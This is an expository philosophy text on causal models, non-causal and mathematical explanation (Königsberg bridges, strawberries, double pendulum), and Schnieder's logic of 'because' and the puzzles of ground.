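Lewis hoped to define causation without mentioning causes. He defined it in terms of counterfactuals, and counterfactuals in terms of the closeness of possible worlds. But suppose you decline to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. It seems you would have won if you had bet, and Lewis's ranking of worlds had trouble giving that result. The natural remedy is to hold fixed whatever your bet wouldn't have influenced, but influence is a causal notion, so the definition would again depend on causes.

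A related complaint is that interventionists don't say what makes their counterfactuals true. Other philosophers have proposed that laws of nature do, or the powers that objects have. Woodward replies that an ordinary scientific explanation is enough, as when Newton's theory of gravity explains why a bottle would fall if someone dropped it. This should be enough for anyone who wants to explain falling bottles, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know what it is, in general, for one thing to depend on another.

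### Which variables?

The verdicts also depend on which variables the model contains. If it includes only the two throws and the shattering, the equation is BS = ST or BT. Suzy's and Billy's throws then play identical roles, so no definition that uses only the equation and the actual values can distinguish them. In the 2005 version, both throws are causes.

Adding variables can also turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. Suppose we add three variables to the model of Alice's tan, recording whether she was tanned by the Roman sun alone, by the salon alone or by both. If we hold the first two at their actual value, 0, and remove the trip, she can't be tanned by both either, so she is pale. In this larger model, the 2015 version counts the trip, the sun and the salon each as a cause by itself.

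Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the choice of model as an advantage, because it focuses the argument on which model best represents what happened. Lawyers who disagree about whose shot killed someone may cite evidence that the bullet entered from the left, and a model without a variable for such evidence can't represent their disagreement. The choice of variables can also change what counts as a cause. If a single variable records which track a train took, flipping the switch isn't a cause of the train's arrival. The flip is a cause if each track has its own variable, because the model then includes the possibility that the switch points left and the train still doesn't take the left-hand track. Halpern and Pearl think the two models describe different situations, and that anyone who uses one of them has to defend it.

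Some of the changes are harder to defend in this way. Halpern reports an example in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. In the 2005 version, the votes for B are not causes of A's victory. But suppose there is a third candidate, who receives no votes. We can now imagine that eight of A's voters had chosen this candidate. If one of B's voters had done so too, A and the third candidate would have tied 9–9, so that person's vote for B counts as a cause of A's victory. The 2015 version avoids this result because under it we can't move the eight votes.

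A model that seems natural may still be too coarse. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard who doesn't know this puts in an antidote. The target survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and both are true. The equation has the same form as the one for a forest fire that either lightning or a match would have started. Most people would call the match a cause of the fire but deny that the antidote caused the survival. The 2005 version counts both the match and the antidote as causes, and the 2015 version counts each as only part of a cause.

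Halpern and Hitchcock deal with such pairs by ranking situations by how normal they are. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald replies that anyone who thinks causation is objective has reason to resist bringing norms into it, and instead proposes a principle for deciding which models are apt. Adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison can help. The variable's actual value is 0, and the 2005 sufficiency condition lets us hold it there. With poison in the coffee, the victim would then have died despite the antidote, so the antidote is no longer a cause. But we need a reason to include this variable besides getting the answer we wanted.

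## Can a fact be explained without causes?

In the 1730s the city of Königsberg had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and nobody had managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Leonhard Euler explained why. Each time a walker passes through a piece of land, she uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. A piece with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where her walk starts or ends, so such a walk is possible only if at most two pieces have an odd number. In Königsberg all four did, since one had five bridges and the others had three each. Euler's explanation of why everyone failed relies on the arrangement of the bridges and his theorem, and not on what any particular walker did.

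Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, gives a simpler example. A mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and fails because 23 is not divisible by 3.

Two other candidates involve hardly any mathematics. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died. Jaegwon Kim argued in 1974 that this can't be ordinary causation, since the influence would have to reach her instantly, however far away she was. And the set {Socrates}, whose only member is Socrates, exists because Socrates exists, although he does nothing to produce it.

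### Widows and sets

Many philosophers say that in the last two cases one fact grounds another, meaning that the second holds in virtue of the first. They usually assume that grounding runs in only one direction, and that the full grounds of a fact guarantee it. The full ground in the widow's case must therefore include the marriage as well as the death.

Necessarily, the set {Socrates} exists if and only if Socrates does. Each fact guarantees the other, and if either had failed to hold, so would the other. Yet hardly anyone would say that Socrates exists because the set does. This is why philosophers who appeal to grounding want more than a guarantee. Grounding also settles which fact explains the other, which necessity leaves open.

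According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "unionists" hold that to ground a fact is to explain it in a distinctive way, while "separatists" hold that ground is a relation in the world that backs the explanation, much as causation backs causal explanations. Unionists can't use ground to say why the explanation of the set runs in one direction, because they take the grounding claim and the explanatory claim to be the same. Separatists can, but they then have to say how a relation in the world makes anything intelligible to us.

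### More than causally necessary

Lange admits that the numbers of strawberries and children are causes of the mother's failure to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children. With 24 strawberries she would have succeeded, so the numbers pass Woodward's test for causes. But he argues that they explain her failure by making success mathematically impossible, not by being causes. Even a pseudo-process, such as a moving pattern of shadows, could not divide 23 things equally into three groups. On Lange's account, a mathematical explanation shows that the fact being explained had to hold in a stronger sense than causal laws can supply, since gravity might have been weaker than it is but 23 could not have been divisible by 3.

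An explanation can use mathematics and still be causal. To derive the electric field around a charged wire, physicists need the fact that the integral of the cosine from −90 to 90 degrees is 2. But the derivation also relies on Coulomb's law, which is about causes, so Lange counts the explanation as causal. He says the same of the explanation that bees build hexagonal cells because natural selection favoured bees that saved wax. Mathematics does explain the narrower fact that if bees divide a flat comb into equal cells, no other shape would take less wax than hexagons. Thomas Hales proved the theorem behind this in 1999.

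Lange's most elaborate example is a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the bob of another. In the simplest kind there are four positions in which it will stay if left at rest, with each arm pointing straight up or straight down. A physicist can find them by calculating the forces on the two bobs. But two angles fix the pendulum's position, and each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the possible positions form a surface shaped like that of a doughnut. If we plot the pendulum's potential energy over this surface, the positions of rest are the minima, the maxima and the saddle points (which are like mountain passes), and their numbers obey the equation

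minima − saddle points + maxima = 0.

A double pendulum's potential energy must have at least one minimum and one maximum, so it also has at least two saddle points, and the pendulum has at least four positions of rest. The same argument applies if the pendulum has springs or uneven weights. Lange concludes that this argument explains why two very different double pendulums both have at least four positions of rest, whereas calculating the forces separately for each would make the match look like a coincidence.

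The argument does use a law of nature, Newton's second law, under which a body at rest stays at rest if no net force acts on it. Lange replies that this law is more necessary than the laws about particular forces. If gravity had weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, the second law would still have held.

Lange does not offer this as a theory of every non-causal explanation. For example, Mark Twain was as tall as Samuel Clemens because they were the same man, an explanation that involves neither mathematics nor a law. Reutlinger and Saatsi (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, class Lange as a pluralist, someone who thinks that different kinds of explanation need different theories. Salmon was also a pluralist, since he accepted both causal and unifying explanations. A pluralist can treat each example separately, but leaves open what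 makes them all explanations. Monists look for a single theory of both causal and non-causal explanation.

### Building more bridges

The monist theory that philosophers have discussed most extends Woodward's idea that an explanation says what would have been different. According to Reutlinger, in *Does the Counterfactual Theory of Explanation Apply to Non-Causal Explanations in Metaphysics?*, some generalisations and a statement of the circumstances explain a fact if they meet three conditions:

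1. All the statements, including the explanandum, are at least approximately true.
2. The generalisations and circumstances entail the explanandum, or give it some probability.
3. The generalisations support at least one counterfactual on which the explanandum, or its probability, would have been different if the circumstances had been.

In Euler's case, the generalisation is his theorem that a connected network allows such a walk if and only if none or exactly two of its points have an odd number of connections. The circumstances are that all four pieces of land had an odd number of bridges. Both statements are true, and together they entail that everyone failed. For the third condition, imagine that the city had built more bridges between its two islands and two river banks:

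| Arrangement | Bridges at each piece of land | Odd numbers | Possible walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 5, 3, 3, 3 | Four | None |
| One more bridge, joining the two banks | 5, 3, 4, 4 | Two | From one island to the other |
| A further bridge, joining the two islands | 6, 4, 4, 4 | None | From anywhere, returning to the start |

Reutlinger says that people would not have failed in such arrangements. Strictly, they could have succeeded, but someone would still have had to find the route. Only the possibility of the walk depends on the number of bridges.

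Unlike Woodward, Reutlinger doesn't require the counterfactuals to describe interventions. He separates causal from non-causal explanations by the kind of dependence they involve. Causal dependence, for example, has a direction in time, holds between distinct things, and is contingent. The link between the bridges and the possible walks is not contingent, because it follows from Euler's theorem.

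The theory also seems to fit the example of Xanthippe's widowhood, since she would not have become a widow that day if Socrates had not died. Reutlinger thinks it "only mildly speculative" to extend the theory to every grounding explanation whose grounds might not have held.

### Clapton and the other musicians

Roski (2020), in *Metaphysical explanations and the counterfactual theory of explanation*, argues that the counterfactual theory can't be extended to metaphysical explanations. For example, one ground of the fact that there are musicians is that Eric Clapton is a musician, and many philosophers accept that there are musicians because he is one. But there would still be musicians if he weren't one.

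Reutlinger's third condition requires only one change that would make a difference, and Roski finds one: if Clapton weren't a musician and nobody else were either, there would be no musicians. But if we may add anything to the if-clause, any contingent fact depends on any other, and the condition excludes nothing. For example, if Clapton weren't a musician and Mount Everest had no snow, Everest would have no snow. We could allow only small changes to the actual circumstances, but that would rule out a world without musicians, and Clapton would then no longer help to explain why there are musicians.

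A defender might borrow a remedy from causal models. When Alice went both to sunny Rome and to a salon, we could test the effect of the trip by supposing that she had skipped the salon. Similarly, we could write an equation on which there are musicians if Clapton is one, or his neighbour is, and so on, and then set everyone else to "not a musician". No such equation connects Clapton with the snow on Everest. Roski notes the similarity but adds that philosophers dispute whether these equations suit non-causal cases. We would also need to know which facts ground which before we could write the equation. The counterfactual would then follow from the grounding claim, and it is hard to see how it could make that claim explanatory.

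Roski also objects to the second condition. "If a thing's set exists, the thing exists" is as true and as general as its converse. Together with the circumstance that {Mars} exists, this generalization entails that Mars exists, and Mars would not have existed if {Mars} hadn't. All three conditions hold, so they imply that the set explains the planet. This is the flagpole problem again, but Reutlinger can't rule out this explanation by replying that the set doesn't cause the planet, because the planet doesn't cause the set either.

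Roski holds on to monism by suggesting that all explanations may report a relation of dependence that has a direction and obeys laws, with causation and ground as two examples. This account would cover both the Clapton and Mars cases, but only by taking the direction of ground for granted.

### If 23 had been divisible by 3

Reutlinger varied the bridges but kept the theorem fixed. But the theorem is part of the explanans, and if explanations work by showing what makes a difference, we might also ask what would have happened if the mathematics had been different. Take the sentence "If 23 had been divisible by 3, the mother would have succeeded." If we judge it by the closest possible worlds in which 23 is divisible by 3, it is trivially true, because there are no such worlds. So are "If 23 had been divisible by 3, the mother would have failed" and "If 23 had been divisible by 3, Königsberg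 would have had eight bridges." We therefore can't use such sentences to work out what the arithmetic is relevant to.

Reutlinger describes three possible responses without choosing among them. We could deny that necessary facts explain in this way, accept that the counterfactual theory needs a second theory to supplement it, or find an account on which some of these counterfactuals are true and others false. Roski reports that most defenders of counterfactual theories of non-causal explanation assume that such an account can be found, but no settled account exists.

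One common proposal adds impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. The closest worlds where 23 is divisible by 3 would be those that otherwise resemble ours as much as possible, and in them the mother succeeds. But we need to say how much of arithmetic stays the same. If 3 × 7 is still 21, 3 × 8 is still 24, and no whole number lies between 7 and 8, then 23 is still not divisible by 3, so something else has to change, and it isn't obvious what.

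Mark Povich makes a different proposal in his 2025 book *Rules to Infinity*. He thinks that mathematical truths express rules for using our concepts, according to DeWitt's review of the book, *Mark Povich, Rules to Infinity* (2026). On this view, supposing that 23 is divisible by 3 means asking what would follow if we revised the rules for "23" or "divisible". Povich also means this to answer an objection from Jaakko Kuorikoski. Kuorikoski argued that a useful counterfactual has to be about the same thing under different conditions, and that if we change the properties of 23, nothing settles whether we are still talking about 23. Povich replies that the term stays the same, and that we can identify it by its form. DeWitt doubts that this will persuade the many philosophers who think that changing a concept's meaning gives us a different concept.

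Anyone who only wants to explain the mother's failure can avoid the problem by varying the number of strawberries, since she could have had 24. This doesn't work when the explanans contains only necessary facts, as in Reutlinger's example that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" is true because 1 + 1 = 2.

### Running the argument backwards

Suppose Mary did share her strawberries equally among her three children. Since 23 is not divisible by 3, she didn't have 23 strawberries. This conclusion follows from the same arithmetic as strictly as before, but the sharing doesn't explain why she didn't have 23. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, construct such a reversal for each of Lange's examples. If Marta crosses every bridge in a city exactly once, then either zero or two of its pieces of land have an odd number of bridges. Her walk is strong evidence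 about the city's layout, but the way people built the bridges explains that layout better.

Craver and Povich conclude that these explanations get their direction from facts about the world, not from the mathematics. For example, the children's shares come out of the pile, and the layout of a city limits the walks one can take in it. They don't claim that all such facts are causal, so their objection allows for non-causal explanations but counts against the claim that mathematical necessity explains by itself.

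According to *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), Lange replies that the reversed versions lack something the originals have. When we ask why nobody crossed the bridges, we understand their arrangement to be part of the task. If a bridge had collapsed halfway through, the walk would not have counted as an attempt. Marta's walk is not part of the city's having its layout in the same way. Craver and Povich had expected an answer like this, and pointed out that the question can be worded to include the other fact too. "Why weren't there 23 strawberries in the pile that Mary shared equally?" presupposes the sharing, just as Lange's question presupposes the numbers. Lange therefore needs a rule about what a question may presuppose, and the rule has to do more than ban the reversals.

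Povich's later answer uses a trefoil, the simplest kind of knot, which can't be undone without cutting it. Suppose Terry has one in his shoelace. If trefoil knots could be undone, his could be too, and this holds in every possible world where he has a trefoil. In the reversed case, the fact to be explained is that the knot Terry untied was not a trefoil. In some worlds where this is true, he untied another kind of knot, and the fact that it wasn't a trefoil has nothing to do with whether trefoils can be undone. So the dependence holds in all the relevant worlds in only one direction. However, Povich now explains why Terry's knot can't be undone, rather than why Terry failed to undo it. He also relies on a counterfactual with an impossible if-clause, so his answer works only if his account of such counterfactuals does.

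### Causes after all?

On Lewis's broad view of causal explanation, the fact that 23 isn't divisible by three may explain causally, since it implies that no causal process ever ends with 23 whole strawberries in three equal shares. Lange answers that every fact gives causal information of this kind. For example, the fact that the cat is on the mat implies that nothing is an effect of its being elsewhere. So even when a fact that explains something gives causal information, we can't infer that it explains by giving that information. According to Reutlinger and Saatsi, Strevens defends causal accounts in another way. He thinks that, in the cases he discusses, the mathematics helps scientists grasp which causes matter and how.

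Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) make a more direct attack in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?* They argue that arithmetic alone doesn't limit what happens to fruit. We also need the fact that strawberries keep their identity and don't gain or lose mass while someone hands them out. If they merged like drops of water, 23 of them might well become 21. These are contingent facts about how strawberries behave, and Lange includes them only by treating them as part of the question. The explanation of the double pendulum has a similar problem. The equation for its positions of rest holds only if its potential energy is mathematically well behaved, and we need to know about the forces to find out whether it is.

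Jha and colleagues then present Lange with a dilemma. If we may move contingent facts into the question, we can turn any application of mathematics into a mathematical explanation. Trigonometry would then explain why, given the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the way light travels, the flagpole's shadow is 17.3 metres long. If we may not move contingent facts into the question, the strawberries need a causal explanation like anything else. They add that the narrow fact about honeycombs holds equally for anyone who divides a sheet of paper into equal cells, so it isn't really about bees.

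Lange had already accepted roughly this result for the shadow, on the ground that the question has changed. The original question was why the shadow is 17.3 metres long, and the new one is why it has that length if all those conditions hold. *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations* (Lange 2025) denies that his account turns every causal explanation involving mathematics into a mathematical one. He seems right that these are two questions, and that only the first needs an answer about light. But each condition we add to the question leaves less about the shadow to explain. The strawberries are a better case for him, because a mother who asks why she keeps failing already knows how many strawberries and children she has, and that strawberries don't merge.

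The sceptics' arguments don't extend to the set {Socrates}. It has no causal history to describe, and no contingent law connects it with its member. Lewis stated his thesis only for events, so he could accept that the set exists because Socrates does. Someone who thinks all explanations are causal has to deny this.

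## What logic does non-causal "because" obey?

If the set {Socrates} exists because Socrates does, then Socrates exists, and it is not the case that he exists because the set does. Both conclusions seem to follow from the meaning of "because", much as "it is raining" follows from "it is raining and cold". In 2011 Schnieder proposed a calculus, a system of rules for such inferences. He designed it for non-causal explanations and left open whether it covers others.

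He starts from the idea that a sentence built with "and", "or", "not" or "if" has its truth value because of the truth values of its parts. Classical logic already lets us infer "it is raining or snowing" from "it is raining". If Schnieder is right, we may also infer that it is raining or snowing *because* it is raining. Each way of building a sentence has its own rules:

| From | We may infer |
|---|---|
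| p | (p or q) because p |
| q | (p or q) because q |
| p, together with q | (p and q) because p; (p and q) because q |
| not-p | (if p, then q) because not-p |
| q | (if p, then q) because q |
| p | not-not-p because p |
| not-p, together with not-q | not-(p or q) because not-p; not-(p or q) because not-q |
| not-p | not-(p and q) because not-p |
| not-q | not-(p and q) because not-q |
| p, together with not-q | not-(if p, then q) because p; not-(if p, then q) because not-q |

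"If p, then q" is the conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when p is true and q is false. So the fact that p is false, or the fact that q is true, is enough to explain why the conditional is true.

Three more rules concern "because" itself:

- Factivity: from "p because q", infer p and infer q.
- Asymmetry: from "p because q", infer that it is not the case that q because p.
- Transitivity: from "p because q" and "q because r", infer "p because r".

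The rule for "and" is the hardest to accept. It allows "It is raining and cold because it is raining", which gives only half of what makes "It is raining and cold" true. Schnieder answers that ordinary explanations, such as that of Xanthippe's widowhood, are incomplete too. He admits that some cases sound worse, such as "Every car in town weighs more than 100 kilos because this car does", which is odd unless there is only one car in town. He suspects that such sentences are true but misleading. If they are false, he says, his rules describe a looser notion that also covers "because, among other things".

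Savas Tsohatzidis argued in 2015 that the central rules are invalid and that Schnieder had not accounted for the intuition behind them. Schnieder criticised these arguments in *In defence of a logic for 'because'* (2016) and gave an independent argument for the rules. Someone who thinks the rules misdescribe English can still use them for the looser notion of being part of the reason why, since the rain is part of the reason why it is raining and cold.

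### Two short proofs

The first result is that if p, then not-not-p because p.

1. Suppose p.
2. By the rule for double negation, not-not-p because p.
3. So if p, then not-not-p because p.

The second is that nothing explains itself.

1. Suppose that p because p.
2. Asymmetry lets us swap the two sides and deny the result. Both sides are p, so swapping them changes nothing, and we get: it is not the case that p because p.
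3. This contradicts the supposition. So it is not the case that p because p.

If p is true, "not-not-p because p" is true and "p because p" is false. The two sentences differ only in their first clause, and those clauses, "not-not-p" and "p", are true in exactly the same possible worlds and follow from each other in classical logic. "Because" is therefore hyperintensional, which means that replacing a clause with a necessarily equivalent one can change whether the whole sentence is true.

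We can reach this conclusion without the calculus. The set {2} contains a prime number because it contains 2 and 2 is prime. It is necessarily true that the set contains a prime, and also that 23 is not divisible by 3. If necessarily equivalent clauses were interchangeable, it would follow that 23 is not divisible by 3 because {2} contains 2 and 2 is prime, which is false. Most philosophers who work on truth also accept that the proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white, and not the reverse, although neither could hold without the other. A theory that distinguishes sentences only by the worlds in which they are true can't explain either example. The counterfactual theory had the same problem with Mars and the set {Mars}.

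It is hard to say how fine these distinctions should be. John is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man. On a common view of definitions, "John is a bachelor" and "John is an unmarried man" have the same content. If "because" depends only on the content of its clauses, we can swap them and conclude that John is an unmarried man because he is a bachelor. But "because" is asymmetric, so both claims can't be true. *A Puzzle About ‘Because’* (Schnieder, 2010) raises a puzzle of this kind and considers four solutions. One could deny that a word and its definition have exactly the same content, but then replacing a word with its synonym could make a true "because" sentence false.

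### Consistency by counting symbols

Schnieder proves that nobody can derive a contradiction from his rules alone. The proof gives "because" an artificial meaning. Let "p because q" be true if and only if p and q are both true and the sentence in the place of p contains more symbols than the sentence in the place of q. The other connectives keep their usual meanings. With this reading, every rule leads from truths to truths:

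- The rules in the table always explain a longer sentence by a shorter one. Even "p → q", the symbolic form of "if p, then q", has three symbols, and "¬p" has two.
- Factivity holds because both clauses have to be true.
- Asymmetry holds because two sentences can't each be longer than the other.
- Transitivity holds because if one sentence is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third.

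We cannot derive both a sentence and its negation. Both would then be true on this reading, which is impossible because "not" has its usual meaning.

The reading is absurd as an account of what "because" means. It makes "Snow is not black because grass is green" true, since a negated sentence letter is longer than a plain one. But a consistency proof needs only one reading on which all the rules preserve truth. Schnieder also uses it to prove that his rules yield no new theorems in the part of the language without "because", so anyone who accepts classical logic can add the rules without changing it.

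### Why snow is white or not white

A tautology, such as "snow is white or snow is not white", is true whatever the truth values of its simplest parts. Snow is white, so by the rule for "or", this tautology is true because snow is white. If snow had been black, the tautology would have been true because snow was not white, so in either case an ordinary fact about snow explains a truth of logic.

Schnieder proves that every tautology of propositional logic is likewise explained by a truth that is not a logical truth. No tautology is just a sentence letter or a negated letter, so one of the rules always gives a shorter sentence that explains it. By factivity, this shorter sentence is true. If it is not a letter or a negated letter either, the rules give a still shorter sentence that explains it, and by transitivity that sentence also explains the original tautology. Sentences are finite, so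 the process ends with a letter or a negated letter, which is never a logical truth.

If p is false, the sentence "not-(p and not-p)" is true because not-p. If p is true, the sentence is true because not-not-p, which is true because p, so by transitivity the sentence is true because p. We can therefore prove that one of these explanations is correct without knowing which.

On Schnieder's account, the explanation of a logical truth can vary from world to world, as long as there always is one. Many philosophers would object that logical truths don't depend on how the world happens to be. Schnieder replies that calling a truth necessary means only that it could not have been false, which leaves open what explains it. We can also know a priori that a tautology has some explanation, and therefore that it is true. He doesn't rule out that a law of logic also explains the same tautology.

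His most helpful reply is that the colour of snow explains why the sentence is true, but not why it is *logically* true. Still, someone who asks why snow is either white or not white probably wants to know why there is no third possibility, and the law is a better answer to that question. The theorem also conflicts with the simple counterfactual theory, since the tautology would have been true even if snow had not been white. The example of Clapton and the other musicians raised the same difficulty.

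The rules don't depend on classical logic, so intuitionists, who don't accept every instance of "p or not-p", can adopt them too. But they can derive only that if "p or not-p" is true, one of its halves explains it.

### Socrates and the gods

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what makes pious things pious, and Euthyphro answers that they are what the gods love. If this is the right account, pious things are pious because the gods love them. But Euthyphro believes that the gods have good reasons for what they love, and he admits that they love pious things because those things are pious. Once we extend the calculus with the standard rules for "every", we can state Socrates's objection like this:

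1. The gods love every pious thing because it is pious.
2. Take any pious thing. The gods love it because it is pious.
3. By asymmetry, it is not the case that this thing is pious because the gods love it.
4. We could have picked any pious thing, so none of them is pious because the gods love it.

The argument works even if the gods love all pious things and nothing else. Euthyphro may have found a necessary and sufficient condition for piety, but he has not said what makes things pious.

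Asymmetry applies only if "because" has the same meaning in Euthyphro's account and in his admission. The account says what makes something pious, while the admission gives the gods' reason for loving it, and many philosophers think that explanations by reasons are causal. If "because" has separate causal and grounding senses, as Shaheen's linguistic test suggested, it can be asymmetric in each sense and still allow both that a thing is pious because the gods love it and that they love it because it is pious. Socrates can reply, without relying on asymmetry, that if being pious consisted in being loved by the gods, their reason for loving a pious thing would be that they love it, which isn't a reason.

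### Full grounds and partial grounds

When p and q are both true, Schnieder's rules give "p and q" and "p or q" the same explanations. Each is true because p, and each is true because q. But p alone guarantees "p or q" and not "p and q". "Because" can't express this difference, since we use it for both complete and incomplete explanations.

*Guide to Ground* (Fine 2012) explicitly distinguishes full from partial ground by allowing several facts to ground another fact together. A full ground is sufficient for what it grounds. A partial ground is a fact that, alone or with others, is a full ground. *The Logic of Grounding* (Correia 2024) classifies Schnieder's system as a logic of partial ground.

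Fine thinks we can't define full ground in terms of partial ground, because "p and q" and "p or q" have the same partial grounds but different full ones. A Harvard course handout, *Fine on Grounding (Pt. 2)* (2013), accepts the conclusion but finds the argument incomplete. The two compounds share their partial grounds only when both are true, and a cleverer definition might use the cases where only "p or q" is true. The compounds also differ in which further facts they partially ground.

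Fine also distinguishes immediate from mediate ground. The facts p and q immediately ground "p and q". Together with r, they ground "(p and q) and r" only mediately, through "p and q". "Because" covers both cases, as it must if it is transitive. Fine gives a counterexample to defining an immediate ground as one with nothing in between. The fact p immediately grounds "p or (p or p)" because p is the first half, but p also grounds the whole through the second half, "p or p".

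Francesca Poggiolesi has studied a notion that she calls complete immediate grounding, which collects everything relevant one step down. Her definition is proof-theoretic, meaning that it relies on what we can derive from what. Roughly, we must be able to derive the explanandum from its grounds, and the negation of the explanandum from the negations of its grounds. The grounds must also be less complex than the explanandum. If only one half of "p or q" is true, denying that half doesn't yield the negation of the whole, so she adds the condition that the other half is false. The three notions give different results for the same sentences:

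| Explanandum | "Because" | Full grounds (Fine) | Complete immediate ground (Poggiolesi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | because p; because q | p and q together | p and q together |
| p or q, both true | because p; because q | p alone; q alone; both together | p and q together |
| p or q, only p true | because p | p alone | p, on condition that q is false |

Fine's rules also limit what can ground a compound. Whatever grounds "p and q", for example, must do so by way of p and q. *Paradoxes of Ground* (2023), another handout, describes a possible exception. A professor asked when his class should meet answers "Mondays and Wednesdays". His decision seems to make it the case that the class meets on both days directly, without first making it the case that it meets on Mondays. Someone who sides with Fine can reply that the decision settles both days by settling each one. The example doesn't seem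 clear enough to decide the matter.

Fine and Schnieder agree that not-not-p holds because p does. But Fine's rules conflict with his theory of meaning from the same chapter. On that theory, what a sentence expresses depends on which states of the world make it true. The same states make "p" and "not-not-p" true, so the two sentences express the same fact, and a fact can't ground itself. Correia concludes that there are two notions of ground. Worldly ground depends only on how the world is, while representational ground also depends on how a sentence represents it. Schnieder's rules fit the second notion. A philosopher who thinks ground is part of the world's structure can therefore accept what Schnieder says about {Socrates} and still reject his rule for double negation.

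### From a dent to a sphere

Schnieder accepts transitivity but notes that it is controversial. In a well-known counterexample that Jonathan Schaffer published in 2012, a ball has a small dent, and S is its exact shape. The ball has shape S partly because it has the dent, and it is more or less spherical because it has shape S. By transitivity, it is more or less spherical partly because it has the dent, but surely it is more or less spherical *despite* the dent.

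Schaffer attributes this failure of transitivity to hidden contrasts in grounding statements. The dent explains why the ball has shape S rather than being a perfect sphere. Its having shape S rather than, say, being a cube explains why it is more or less spherical rather than not. The alternatives in the two steps don't match, so we can't join the steps. Someone who wants to keep transitivity can instead reject the first step and argue that the ball has a dent because of its exact shape, not the other way round. This reply seems plausible for the ball, since specifying its exact shape already specifies the dent, but it might not work for every example of this kind.

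Without transitivity, Schnieder would have to weaken his theorem about tautologies. Facts about snow would still explain the simplest tautologies. More complex ones would be linked to those facts by a chain of explanations, but would not be true *because* of them. Fine's logic would need less revision, according to deRosset's *Better Semantics for Ground*, because we could read its rules as a logic of chains of ground.

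Asymmetry implies that nothing explains itself, as the second proof showed. Leuenberger (2023) points out that the reverse implication holds only given transitivity. So someone who gives up transitivity can deny that anything explains itself and still allow two facts to explain each other.

### Something is true

Fine's *Some Puzzles of Ground* (2010) raised a problem for asymmetry. Lovett's *The puzzles of ground* (2019) gives a simple version that relies on two principles. The first is that a proposition is true because things are as it says, so the proposition that snow is white is true because snow is white. The second is that a "something" sentence is true because of each of its instances, so something is white because this snowball is. Schnieder accepts the first and suggests the second as an extension of his calculus. The problem arises with the fact that something is true.

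1. The proposition that something is true is itself true.
2. By the first principle, this proposition is true because something is true.
3. The proposition is one of the things that are true. By the second principle, something is true because this proposition is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 violate asymmetry. By transitivity, they also imply that something is true because something is true.

Schnieder's consistency proof doesn't cover the extended system, because it relies on an explained sentence being longer than the sentence that explains it. One step explains "something is true" by a sentence that names a proposition, and the other explains that sentence by "something is true". However we count the symbols in the proposition's name, the two sentences can't each be longer than the other.

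Changing our view of truth isn't enough to solve the problem, because Stephan Krämer's *A simpler puzzle of ground* presents a variant that doesn't mention truth. Snow is white, so something is the case. The fact that something is the case is itself an instance of that generalisation. If each instance explains the generalisation, then something is the case because something is the case.

Fine considered denying that anything is true, by analogy with some treatments of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Lovett objects that something obviously is true. Johannes Korbmacher instead proposes replacing truth with a hierarchy. First-level truth applies only to sentences that don't mention truth, second-level truth applies to sentences that mention at most first-level truth, and so on. The proposition that something is true at the first level can then be true only at the second, so it is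 no longer an instance of itself. But if Mueller says that everything Trump says is false, and Trump says the same of Mueller, each means to include the other's remark, and the hierarchy doesn't allow both to do so.

A simpler remedy is to weaken the principle about instances. Fine discusses a version on which some instance explains the generalisation, but not necessarily every instance. The truth of the proposition that snow is white then explains why something is true, and the truth of the proposition that something is true need not also explain it. The 2013 handout supports giving up the stronger principle with the example of a race that lasts until the king declares it over. Whoever is in the lead at that point wins. The king's decree seems to explain why someone won, whoever it was. If Flo was the winner, it is less clear that someone won because she did.

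This remedy also solves Krämer's variant, but not puzzles about "every". Every proposition is either true or not true, and that claim is itself a proposition, so it is one of its own instances. A general claim seems to depend on all of its instances, so we can't leave out the instance that is the claim itself.

Lovett's own solution starts from weak ground, which allows every fact to ground itself. Roughly, one fact weakly grounds another if the second is the same as "the first, or something else". He then defines strict ground, the usual kind, as weak ground that runs in only one direction. In the puzzle, the two facts weakly ground each other, so neither strictly grounds the other and the contradiction disappears. The snowball's being white still strictly grounds the fact that something is white, because the second fact doesn't even weakly ground the first. But the solution rules out "not-not-p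 because p", because p and not-not-p also weakly ground each other in the logic Lovett favours.

Correia thinks that logics which accept "p or q because p" without restriction should give up asymmetry instead. Socrates's argument would then need some other support. Jack Woods proposes a limited exception to asymmetry, in which a fact may help ground itself only when any other fact could take its place. The fact that something is true may help ground itself, for example, because any other fact would ground it equally well. But we can't replace "it is pious" with an arbitrary fact and still explain why a thing is pious. If a thing were pious because the gods love it, and they loved it because it is pious, then by transitivity it would be pious because it is pious, which Woods's rule still forbids.

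Lovett objects that Woods can't deal with the sentence "This sentence is true", which would be true because it is true. But it is doubtful that this sentence is true, and "because" is factive, meaning that it connects only truths. The objection is therefore weaker when Woods's rule is applied to "because" than when it is applied to notions of ground that can also connect falsehoods. Woods's restriction is probably the best choice for someone who wants to keep both Schnieder's table and Socrates's argument.

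### What the rules don't cover

Schnieder doesn't claim to give the full truth conditions of "because". His rules let us derive new explanations only for sentences built with "and", "or", "not" and "if". From the facts that Socrates exists and that {Socrates} exists, we can't derive that the set exists because he does. We have to supply that explanation as a premise, and can then use the calculus to derive what follows from it. Correia makes a related objection to deRosset and Fine's 2023 theory of meaning for ground. In their theory, a fact can have a ground only if it is built like a conjunction or a disjunction, so they would have to treat the existence of {Socrates} as a compound, and it isn't clear what its parts would be.

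The calculus also fails to capture some inferences that seem trivial, such as the move from "p because (q and r)" to "p because (r and q)". Schnieder is tempted to add a rule for this, but he thinks the rule needs a justification, namely that the order of q and r is only a matter of notation.

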